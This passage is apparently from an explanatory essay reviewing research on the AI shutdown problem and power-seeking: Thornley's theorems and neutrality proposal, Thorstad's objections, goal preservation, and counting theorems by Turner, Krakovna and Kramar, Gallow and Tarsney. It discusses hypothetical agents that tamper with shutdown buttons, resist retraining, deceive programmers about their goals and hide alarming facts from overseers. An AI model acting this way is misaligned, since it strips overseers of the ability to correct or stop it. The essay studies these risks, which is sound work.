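The second theorem implies that an agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often care whether someone presses its button. It adds the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, which means that whenever the agent has no preference between two outcomes, any improvement to one of them creates a preference. Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts and can have a short or a long working life, with between zero and five discoveries in either. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent is indifferent between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four to the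 same long life. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the pairs, so it will care which life it gets in at least 30.

A third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to avoid being shut down. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather make 101 discoveries tomorrow than 50 today, and considers shutting down tomorrow morning no better or worse than spending tomorrow without discovering anything. It will then give up all 50 of today's discoveries to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. This matters because interfering with a switch normally requires some sacrifice, which might otherwise be enough to deter the agent. An impatient agent would be easier to deter, but it would also be bad at any project that takes a while to produce results.

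Thornley's theorems apply to more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues do, because his don't require the agent to maximise expected utility. He uses them mainly as a checklist. To be sure that an agent won't tamper with its shutdown button, developers have to be sure it breaks at least one of the theorems' assumptions.

The easiest assumption to break seems to be that the agent doesn't care about tampering. Developers could train it to dislike tampering, as in the version of the numerical example with a penalty of 0.2. Thornley worries that this dislike may be too narrow or too weak. An agent trained not to stand in front of the button might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one or get another agent to block it. And an agent with only a weak dislike of tampering might do it anyway when it had unusually much to gain, as with the task in the example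 that mattered twice as much. He thinks such training could be part of the solution, but that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rely on it.

### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up the assumption that preferences are complete. A trajectory, in his usage, is one possible course of an agent's life up to shutdown. He wants developers to train agents that have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST).

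Incomplete preferences are common in people. Thornley gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. Someone who valued pistachio and plain mint exactly equally would instead prefer mint with chocolate chips to pistachio. Most people would eventually form a preference if the mint became good enough or bad enough, but no improvement, however large, gives Thornley's agents a preference between a short trajectory and a long one.

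He shows how this would work with an agent that cares only about paperclips. Its operators want to shut it down. If it lets them, it will probably have a short life. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is much more likely to have a long life.

| | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Chance of a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
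| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent instead compares the options one length of life at a time. Allowing shutdown is better in a short life, where it gives one paperclip instead of none, and in a long life, where it gives three instead of two. The agent has no preference for the long life that could outweigh this, so it lets its operators shut it down, even though it is badly misaligned. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another.

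Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, but he argues that this would not lead the agent to resist half the time. In his view, a competent agent never has to choose between a guaranteed short life and a guaranteed long one, because it always thinks there is some chance, however small, that resistance will fail or that the operators will change their minds. Both lengths are therefore possible whatever it does, and it can compare the options at each length as in the table.

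The guarantee holds only when resisting would hinder the agent's goal at least slightly. If resisting made no difference to the goal, the agent would have no reason not to resist, and if resisting helped however long the agent ran, it would have a reason to resist. For example, an agent that copied itself to faster computers might make more paperclips per hour and also become harder to switch off. Its operators would have the same problem even though it wasn't trying to run longer.

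Another worry is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences by offering it a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might foresee this and complete its preferences to protect itself, which would bring back the incentive to resist. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid being exploited by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but he points out that the agent only has to be able to do it, even if doing so is irrational.

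To train neutrality, developers reduce the agent's reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before. The agent then gets the most reward by varying the length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tried this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, and Thornley reports that it worked well. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to more complex agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train than a dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human judgements. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by pleasing them.

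### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's theorem does not show that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when he asks. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers to drop it if he has asked. In his view, the theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, so it doesn't establish what the agent will do once someone has.

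A request could make a difference in two ways. First, it gives the agent information, much as in the off-switch game. Suppose the operators of the agent in the numerical example urgently ask it to stop, and it infers a 10% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster. If success at its task is worth 1 and the disaster counts as a loss of 10, blocking the switch is worth 0.85 − 1 = −0.15. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent shuts down.

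The agent may also care about the request itself. An agent that respects people's wishes will distinguish tampering with a button from tampering with it after someone has asked the agent to stop. Thornley's theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering, so the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent.

Both effects depend on what the agent cares about. If the agent in the example didn't care about the disaster, it would learn from the request only that someone was likely to press the button soon, which would give it more reason to block the switch. Thorstad accepts that defenders could assume agents care little about people, but says they would have to state and support that assumption. Thornley argues that developers will find it hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that agents would cause a catastrophe after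 an emphatic warning, just as his dog's occasional disobedience doesn't show that it would eat him.

Defenders can reply that a dog that drops things when asked may learn to eat them where its owner can't see. Similarly, an agent that obeys shutdown requests but would prefer to keep running has a reason to stop people from making them, perhaps by hiding whatever would alarm them. Thorstad's own statement of the problem covers this, since he requires that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests when its actions would lead to catastrophe. It therefore matters whether training produces respect for people's wishes, which would rule out hiding things from them, or only a narrow habit of obeying requests, which would not. Thornley's worry about narrow and weak dislikes applies here too.

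Thorstad is right that the theorem can't settle this. It shows what follows if an agent prefers to keep running and doesn't mind tampering, but whether real agents would be like that is an empirical question. His example of a dog doesn't settle it either, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to get along with humans, and a disobedient dog can't copy itself elsewhere.

Thorstad also argues that solutions like Thornley's make agents worse at their work. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid. In one example he describes, the game lasts two steps, but the agent can use a move to press a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, because it chooses at random between the shorter and longer game. It would still press the button only half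 the time if the longer game gave access to a thousand coins, so there is no limit to how many coins it could miss.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he would be better off with the money. His mistake is ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed a similar case the year before. The reasoning fails for the taxpayer because he would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

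That answers the charge of bad reasoning, but the agent still fails to collect coins that people wanted. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins collected. A defender could add that the loss arises only when the agent has to extend its own running time. If operators want it to work for longer, they can usually leave it running, and it is safer for them to decide. This defence is weaker for an agent that has to keep itself running on a long project. Such an agent might decline to pay a small fee to renew the rental on its computer if its training had taught it to treat the end of the rental as a shutdown.

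Thornley presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Neutrality has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong, so whether it is worth using depends on how likely agents are to resist without it, as Thorstad says.

### Resistance to having goals changed

An agent might let its operators switch it off but still object to a change of goals, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. Suppose programmers plan to retrain a factory system that makes paperclips to make staples instead. The system may know that it would be content making staples after the change, but still object because its current goal is to make paperclips.

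Even if the programmers explain that they had always meant the agent to make staples, it can understand this fully and still not want to make them. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent may also have a reason to deceive its programmers. If it convinced them that it already wanted to make staples, they would leave its goal alone.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals for this reason. They start from the requirement that an instrumentally rational agent take the means to the goals it has. Someone who wants to run a marathon but never trains violates this requirement, but someone who gives up the goal and then stops training does not. Likewise, an agent that drops a goal is never instrumentally irrational, because it pursues the goal while it has it and afterwards no longer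 has that goal to fail at.

According to the argument, an agent can give up a goal without making a mistake, even if keeping the goal usually makes success more likely. If the argument is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect its goals.

The best reply is that the agent makes its choice while it still has the goal. Suppose the programmers announce at noon that they will retrain the factory system at one o'clock. At noon the system still has the goal of making paperclips, can predict that retraining will prevent this, and may be able to stop the retraining. If it can but does nothing, it fails to use an available means to a goal it still has. Southan and colleagues could answer that the system might also drop the goal at noon, and would then have no reason to object. That is true, but a system that chooses its actions by their expected effect on paperclips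 would drop the goal only for some other reason or because of a fault.

The timing problem matters most for an agent whose goal lapses on its own, as people's interests often do. It matters less for planned retraining, which is how operators would normally correct a system, because the agent learns about the change before undergoing it.

A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* suspects that the whole dispute is about words. In his view, the systems to worry about are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a pill that made him willing to kill, even though he wouldn't have regretted taking it afterward. If having a goal means caring about what happens in that way, it includes caring about what happens after the goal has changed. But not every goal has to be like that. Someone who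 enjoys chess may not mind that he will prefer gardening in ten years. Whether AI systems would guard their goals therefore depends on which kind of goal training gives them, and the timing problem is a useful reminder that training won't necessarily produce the first kind.

Thornley's proposal doesn't cover this form of resistance, and he says he is concerned only with shutdown. A neutral agent that wants paperclips still prefers more of them to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. If its operators retrained it to make staples while it was running, it would make fewer paperclips in a life of any length, so it would have a reason to resist. They could avoid this by switching it off before retraining it. *Human Control* (2023), a paper on how to define control over an AI system, similarly explains that it concentrates on shutdown because a system that has shut down is unlikely to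 resist further corrections.

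## Theorems that say most goals favour power

Thornley's second theorem implies that a useful agent will often care whether it shuts down, but not that it will prefer to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) counted the goals that favour staying on to study how common that preference would be.

They use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It has four main parts:

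- States are the situations the agent can be in.
- Actions are what it can do in each state. The chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier.
- Rewards are numbers, one for each state, for how good it is to be there.
- The discount rate, *γ*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 when it is one step away and 8.1 when it is two steps away. A higher *γ* means a more patient agent.

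Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. They represent a highly intelligent agent by an optimal policy. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted rewards, so their agent never makes a mistake.

For example, suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it shuts down for good. If it turns right, it enters a hall with doors to a workshop, a library and a greenhouse. Once it enters one of these rooms, it stays there for ever.

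### The definition of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

- *V*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would get from *s* onwards with the best policy for a given reward function.
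- *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it already is.
- E means the average over reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is.
- (1 − *γ*) / *γ* turns the total into a reward per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as *γ* approached 1.

Suppose the robot is in the hall, *γ* is 0.9, the hall's reward is 0.3 and the best room's reward is 0.8. The robot gets 0.3 now and 0.8 at every later step. The later rewards total 7.2 after discounting, so *V* is 0.3 + 7.2 = 7.5. Subtracting the hall's reward leaves 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8, the reward of the best room.

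That is for one reward function. If every reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three rooms is worth 3/4 on average, so the hall has a power of 3/4. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because a robot that has shut down has no choice about what comes next. Each added room would raise the hall's power by less than the one before, and nine rooms would bring it only to 9/10.

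The definition assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power using the best policy the agent knows about. Under that definition, an agent gains power by learning, even if its situation stays the same.

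Power also depends on which reward functions are averaged. If the only goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular choice of goals, so they looked at what happens when the same rewards are assigned to different states.

### Counting goals

Suppose the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so the hall's own reward doesn't matter. The shutdown state and the three rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown is best only if its reward is 4, which is true in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 24 cases. Turning right is best in the other 18.

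Turner and colleagues prove two general results for agents that are this patient. Informally, they are:

1. If one state offers all the long-run outcomes that another does, or a copy of them, it has at least as much power for most reward functions.
2. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, separate set, then for most reward functions an optimal agent does at least as well to end up in the first set.

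A copy here means the same outcomes with some of the states' names swapped. From the hall, the robot has a copy of what it has in shutdown, because it can stay in the workshop forever just as it can stay in shutdown forever. It can also reach two other rooms from the hall.

"Most" has a special meaning too. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, in which the larger set of outcomes can't lose. In the example, 18 assignments favour turning right and 6 favour shutdown. To prove the general result, they show that whenever shutdown has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the workshop's gives an assignment that favours turning right. No two assignments turn into the same one, so at least as many favour turning right as favour shutdown.

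The results are harder to apply to impatient agents. Suppose *γ* is 0.5, the hall's reward is 0, shutdown has a reward of 3 and the best room has a reward of 4. Shutting down is worth 3 in total and the room only 2, because the robot reaches the room one step later. Turner and colleagues have versions of the theorems that hold for every discount rate, but these require the two sets of options to match step by step, a kind of symmetry they call hard to satisfy.

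Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents don't always seek power, even if power is the ability to achieve goals. In one of their examples, an agent can go north, to a point from which it can reach three destinations, or north-east, to a point from which it can reach only two of them. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a longer route to those two destinations, so it is best for only a third of reward functions.

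The theorems also apply to states other than shutdown. They imply that a patient agent tends not to stay for ever in any particular state if it has others to choose from. In the example, the library, like shutdown, is best in only 6 of 24 cases. Shutdown differs because the robot gives up all three rooms by choosing it, whereas it can enter the hall and still choose any of them. Turner and colleagues make the same point about Pac-Man, using a situation where a ghost waits on the left. Most reward functions favour going right, even though few resemble the game's real scoring, because a dead player can't go anywhere else.

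"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes from this that agents with optimal policies would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. The paper adds that its results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power, because real agents can rarely see everything that matters in their surroundings and trained policies are rarely optimal.

### Agents that make mistakes

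*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. The settings might be the values the agent places on outcomes, or the reward function developers use to train it.

The main theorem also gives a stronger result. If every setting that leads to one outcome can be changed in *n* distinct ways to lead to others, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the others. In the robot's case, swapping shutdown's reward with each room's in turn changes each of the six assignments that lead to shutdown into three that lead to a room, for a total of 18.

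The theorem covers many kinds of agent, including one that tries out actions, estimates their rewards and picks the best. It even covers a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and walks into Pac-Man's ghost only if the number is 1. It doesn't cover a rule that always walks into the ghost, because no setting changes what that rule does.

The theorem is broad enough to cover rules that have no goals. The number rule, for example, avoids the ghost under five settings out of six without seeking anything. So an agent can tend to stay alive, in the theorem's sense, without having a motive that would lead it to look for new ways of staying alive when people blocked the old ones.

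It also matters what the settings control. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions. If four of them are fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe, an agent that values outcomes will usually climb down, because that leaves it with far more outcomes to choose from. By the same counting argument, an agent that values the actions themselves will usually prefer one of the four fatal actions, and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that value actions less worrying, but also less useful.

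Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable agents. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never learns to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. A better explorer would leave for some rewards and stay for others, so its developers could direct it to more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, in what they describe as speculation, that an agent must similarly be quite capable before changing its rewards could lead it to keep itself running against its designers' wishes. If so, the absence of such behaviour in weak agents would be little evidence about stronger ones.

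### Agents that have been through training

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training.

One example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour in training fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, so the agent may run past the coin if it is later placed somewhere else.

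Next, Krakovna and Kramar put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never took it to any of the states it can now reach, so the rewards for those states could be anything without changing how it behaved in training. They can therefore swap the shutdown state's reward with that of any state the agent can keep returning to. If there are *n* such states and the agent is patient enough, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, leaving aside any that are indifferent. That fraction is 3/4 with three rooms to stay in, as before, and would be 99% with 99 rooms.

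This is closer than the earlier theorems to a prediction about trained agents, but it relies on strong assumptions. One is that no reward is negative. In this model, the agent visits the shutdown state only once but can collect rewards from other states repeatedly. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 once if it shut down and −1 at every step if it carried on, so it would shut down.

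Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from those that fit. The second assumption is the hardest to accept. A person who learns to stop at red lights in Britain will also stop at them in Portugal, although the driving lessons were equally consistent with stopping only in Britain. Trained systems also carry over some of what they have learned, though not always the right part, as CoinRun shows. Developers could also include shutdown in training, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply in its present form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues more generally that theorems with substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

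### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent rather than counting goals. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent maximises the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. It can take resources from one region and use them in another. It will take them even from the region where people live, unless it values leaving that region alone more than what it would gain by using the resources elsewhere, much as in Thorstad's bank robbery example. In the model, the agent trades with others only as long as it gains more from trade than from force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to people who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. The model assumes an agent that maximises a single total, so it can't show that developers will build one.

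In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, one participant asks how sensitive the result is to changes in the model. The participant still expects instrumental convergence to appear in a wide class of simple models and to be relevant to reality. One way to test the sensitivity of the counting theorems is to change the robot's choices slightly.

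### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of harmless states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. In each state it does something purely mental, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has five states, and the robot can stay in any of them indefinitely. With the three rooms, there are now eight places where it can end up. If all eight have different rewards, the best one is in Dreamland in 5 out of 8 assignments of those rewards. By the same reasoning as before, most goals now favour going to Dreamland, but a robot that stays there for ever is about as harmless as one that has shut down.

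Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad options. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then developers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the five states are much the same and value them equally. Dreamland would then count as one state, but defenders would have admitted that the number of states isn't what matters.

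Part of this can be answered, because the theorems count the outcomes an agent can choose between, not all the states it might end up in. A robot that has shut down might end up in a museum, a warehouse or a scrapyard, but it can't choose which. Suppose that it lands in one of five states at random after shutdown, and that the rewards for the eight states are the numbers from 1 to 8. The robot then has to compare the average of the five shutdown rewards with the best of the three hall rewards. Shutdown is better in only one in seven of the possible assignments, even though it leads to more states than the hall does.

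| What the robot can choose instead of the three rooms | Share of assignments in which this is best |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 1 in 4 |
| Any of five Dreamland states | 5 in 8 |
| Any of five Dreamland states that always have equal rewards | 1 in 4 |
| Shutdown that leads to one of five states at random | 1 in 7 |

So defenders have a principled reason to treat Dreamland differently from shutdown, because an agent in Dreamland keeps some control. That doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because the difference between the second and third rows depends only on whether the agent cares which sheep it counts, and the theorems can't settle that. Likewise, if the robot had no preference between the workshop, the library and the greenhouse, they would count as one outcome and the vote would be tied. We can't tell how many real options an agent would lose by shutting down without knowing something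 about what it wants.

A designer who tried to use Dreamland as a safety measure would immediately face this problem. A robot that wanted to make paperclips wouldn't choose Dreamland, no matter how many ways to count sheep it offered.

### Whether permuted goals matter

Thorstad next objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If the robot gives shutdown the highest reward, it shuts down, regardless of the 18 assignments under which it would not.

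The count would matter if the robot could easily have ended up with one of the other assignments. Thorstad doubts this. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He could help her (which he values at 1), rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). Helping has the highest value in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning those numbers, as shutdown does in the robot's case. But his preference for helping isn't luck, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him much more likely to commit one.

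Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), makes the related objection that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, so they show at most that designers should use some judgement. He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that such weak assumptions support only a few convergent goals, such as keeping options open.

Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that counting all permutations equally might not reflect how likely each one is. They replied that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a better reply, since it at least explains where the other goals would come from. Training might not settle an agent's attitude to shutdown in the way that Thorstad's upbringing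 settled his attitude to robbery.

Thorstad's comparison seems fair for a language model trained on millions of pages about right and wrong and given practice in deferring to people, but less so for an agent trained only to win a game, which may never have had reason to form an attitude to shutdown. Even the language model could know that people want to be able to switch it off without caring about that.

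*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, without counting possible goals, that training could itself strengthen the wrong ones. Suppose a system has broad, misaligned goals and realises that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well to avoid the penalty and earns a high reward, and training then reinforces the goals that led it to do so. This argument explains how a dangerous goal might survive training, and it doesn't assume that all possible goals are equally likely. But it does assume that the system already has such a goal, which the counting theorems were partly meant to avoid.

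### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad also objects that the theorems show only that an agent tends to keep its options open and avoid shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would disempower humanity. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent might want it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they offer this as an extrapolation, and say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

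This is a good objection to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe. It weakens the second premise of the combined argument much less, because that premise requires only that the system have a reason to resist interference. An agent that does better by staying on has such a reason, whether or not it wants anything else from us. The robot at the junction could satisfy the second premise by turning right, and nobody would be worse off unless they needed it to stop.

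### Turner's later view

Alexander Turner was lead author of both papers on the counting theorems and has become a critic of how people use the first. In September 2021 he told the AXRP podcast that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the properties we want from a very powerful AI system.

A critic had told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The critic pointed out that the best possible human brain for having descendants would probably know a vast amount at birth, but that this doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed at the time, but has since written that the critic was right and that failing to listen was a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of his work. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. He has more hope for his paper with Tadepalli, which he thinks has a chance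 of applying to realistic agents and training methods.

One of his reasons is that the first paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In real training, as Turner and Tadepalli note, rewards change the network and so affect how it behaves in new situations, but they don't ensure that it will try to get more reward. A child who gets sweets for tidying her room may come to like sweets, tidy rooms or her parents' approval, and we couldn't learn which by counting the possible rewards.

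Turner hasn't withdrawn the mathematics, and he still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting, for example about utility functions an agent might have internally. The theorems could be more useful if researchers learned to read a trained system's goals and to tell which other goals the same training might easily have produced. Researchers could then count goals that real systems could have and give each a realistic weight.

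## Whether power is useful for most goals

Some philosophers have asked whether we could predict that a superintelligent agent would seek power even if we knew nothing about what it wanted. This is a more general form of the question behind the counting theorems, without rewards for states or discount rates.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random. He treats desires as a list of scores, one for every way the world might turn out. The scores also cover Sia's own actions, so it might want to calculate the digits of pi and also dislike stopping to do anything else. His draw meets three conditions:

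- The average score is the same for every outcome.
- A score is as likely to be a given distance above the average as below it.
- The score for one outcome reveals nothing about the score for another.

Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected score. Gallow proves that if Sia has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. For example, it would be as likely to choose dancing as seizing a power station.

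With three or more options, Sia is more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. The expected score of an uncertain option is an average over its possible results, and averages are rarely extreme. The average of ten dice is nearly always close to 3.5, while a single die often shows a 6. The best and worst options are therefore both more likely to have predictable results. In Gallow's example, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, Sia picks the most predictable of three options about 38% of the time and the other two about 33% and 29% of the time. He doubts that this bias leads Sia to seek power. For example, Sia may not know what it would do after becoming more intelligent, so improving itself may leave more to chance.

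Gallow also considers sequences of choices, because looking at a single choice leaves out the main reason to want power, which is that it lets an agent do more later. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when Sia takes one. The first prize has only a 10% chance of being the best of the ten, so Sia has a 90% chance of waiting. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping options open both in agents that make a plan and stick to it and in agents that predict their own later choices and work backwards.

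Similar reasoning favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can make either paperclips or staples, and its programmers offer to change its desires so that it will make staples. There are three possible outcomes:

1. Sia keeps its desires and makes paperclips.
2. Sia keeps its desires and makes staples.
3. Sia changes its desires and makes staples.

If all three scores come from the same distribution, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being the best. Sia accepts the change only if the third is best, so it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time. If it could make ten products instead of two, it would keep them ten times out of eleven. The advantage comes from having a choice later. If the programmers were going to decide what Sia made in either case, the odds would be even. (The argument of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* doesn't affect this result, because Gallow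 doesn't claim that rationality requires agents to keep their desires.)

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that these biases don't make catastrophe the default. An action that a bias makes more likely may still be very unlikely. If you ask people for a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. The biases also don't clearly favor getting rid of people. Trying to get rid of them might leave a lot to chance, because the result would depend on how they responded. A world without people might also give Sia fewer choices to make, since other agents often force decisions on us. People who threatened Sia's desires in some ways might help to satisfy them in others.

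He also argues that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. That makes six possible plans, five of which begin by playing. If Sia were equally likely to choose any plan, it would play the first round five times out of six. Here the bias towards more choices favours risking death, but only because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing more to choose. Outside the game, someone who declines to play Russian roulette can still make choices for the rest of their life.

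Gallow says much less about resources and technology in his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. A commenter on the draft expected most agents with random desires to gather resources and improve their technology early, to have more control later. Gallow replied that there are more plans of this kind, which favors them, but that they also leave more to chance, which counts against them, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. He was confident only that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The commenter answered that these even odds apply to whole plans, whereas the thesis concerns first steps. If nine plans out of ten begin with building better tools, Sia's best plan will usually begin that way, even if Sia is equally likely to prefer any one plan to any other. The commenter also suggested a case that avoids both biases, in which better tools give Sia no extra actions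 but make each action ten times as effective.

Under Gallow's conditions, that extra effect would be worth nothing on average, because distant outcomes are no more likely to score highly than nearby ones. But under most goals we know of, similar outcomes get similar scores. People disagree about how warm a room should be, but a thermostat with ten settings between 10 and 30 degrees will suit more of them than one with ten settings between 19 and 20. The wider range would be no better only if someone who loved 19.3 degrees were as likely as not to hate 19.4. So Gallow found no bias towards technology partly because of his third condition, which is the least realistic of them.

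### Tarsney's definitions of power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, which are sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 60% chance of one outcome and a 40% chance of another.

He too imagines an agent with random goals that always maximises expected value. He assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as one with the same values shuffled among the outcomes, that no assignment is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Suppose this agent must choose between two situations, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more power as the other, strictly convergent if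 it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is practically certain to.

Which of these is true depends on what "a wider range" means. Tarsney considers four possibilities:

| Situation A gives more power than B if | How likely the agent is to choose A |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others | More likely than B |
| From any of B's lotteries, A also lets the agent shift the probabilities slightly in every direction | Practically certain |
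| A offers every lottery that B does, and others, after some outcomes trade places | At least as likely as B |
| After some outcomes trade places, A also allows the slight shifts | More likely than B |

The second row is the strongest result. An agent that isn't indifferent to everything can always improve on B's best lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even take a risk to get into such a position. For example, an agent's expected utility might be 0.6 now, 0.8 with more power, and 0 if its attempt to gain power failed. It will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 25%.

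Tarsney thinks these definitions partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so if staying alive and doing nothing would produce the same result as dying, survival gives the agent every option that death does and usually more. Free information also never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power come close to fitting the definition in the second row if they help with almost any aim, though Tarsney calls this link more tenuous. The argument about survival might not apply to Gallow's Sia, which could care whether it is dead or idle.

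But real choices usually involve trade-offs, so neither situation offers everything the other does. Suppose a travel company will send a customer to one of four towns and makes her two offers. She can rule out one town, and the company will pick one of the other three at random. Or she can name a favourite, which then has a 1/2 chance of being picked, while each of the others has a 1/6 chance. Which offer gives her more power? The table shows her chance of ending up somewhere she likes under each offer.

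| Customer | Rules out a town | Names a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every town except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one town | 1/3 | 1/2 |

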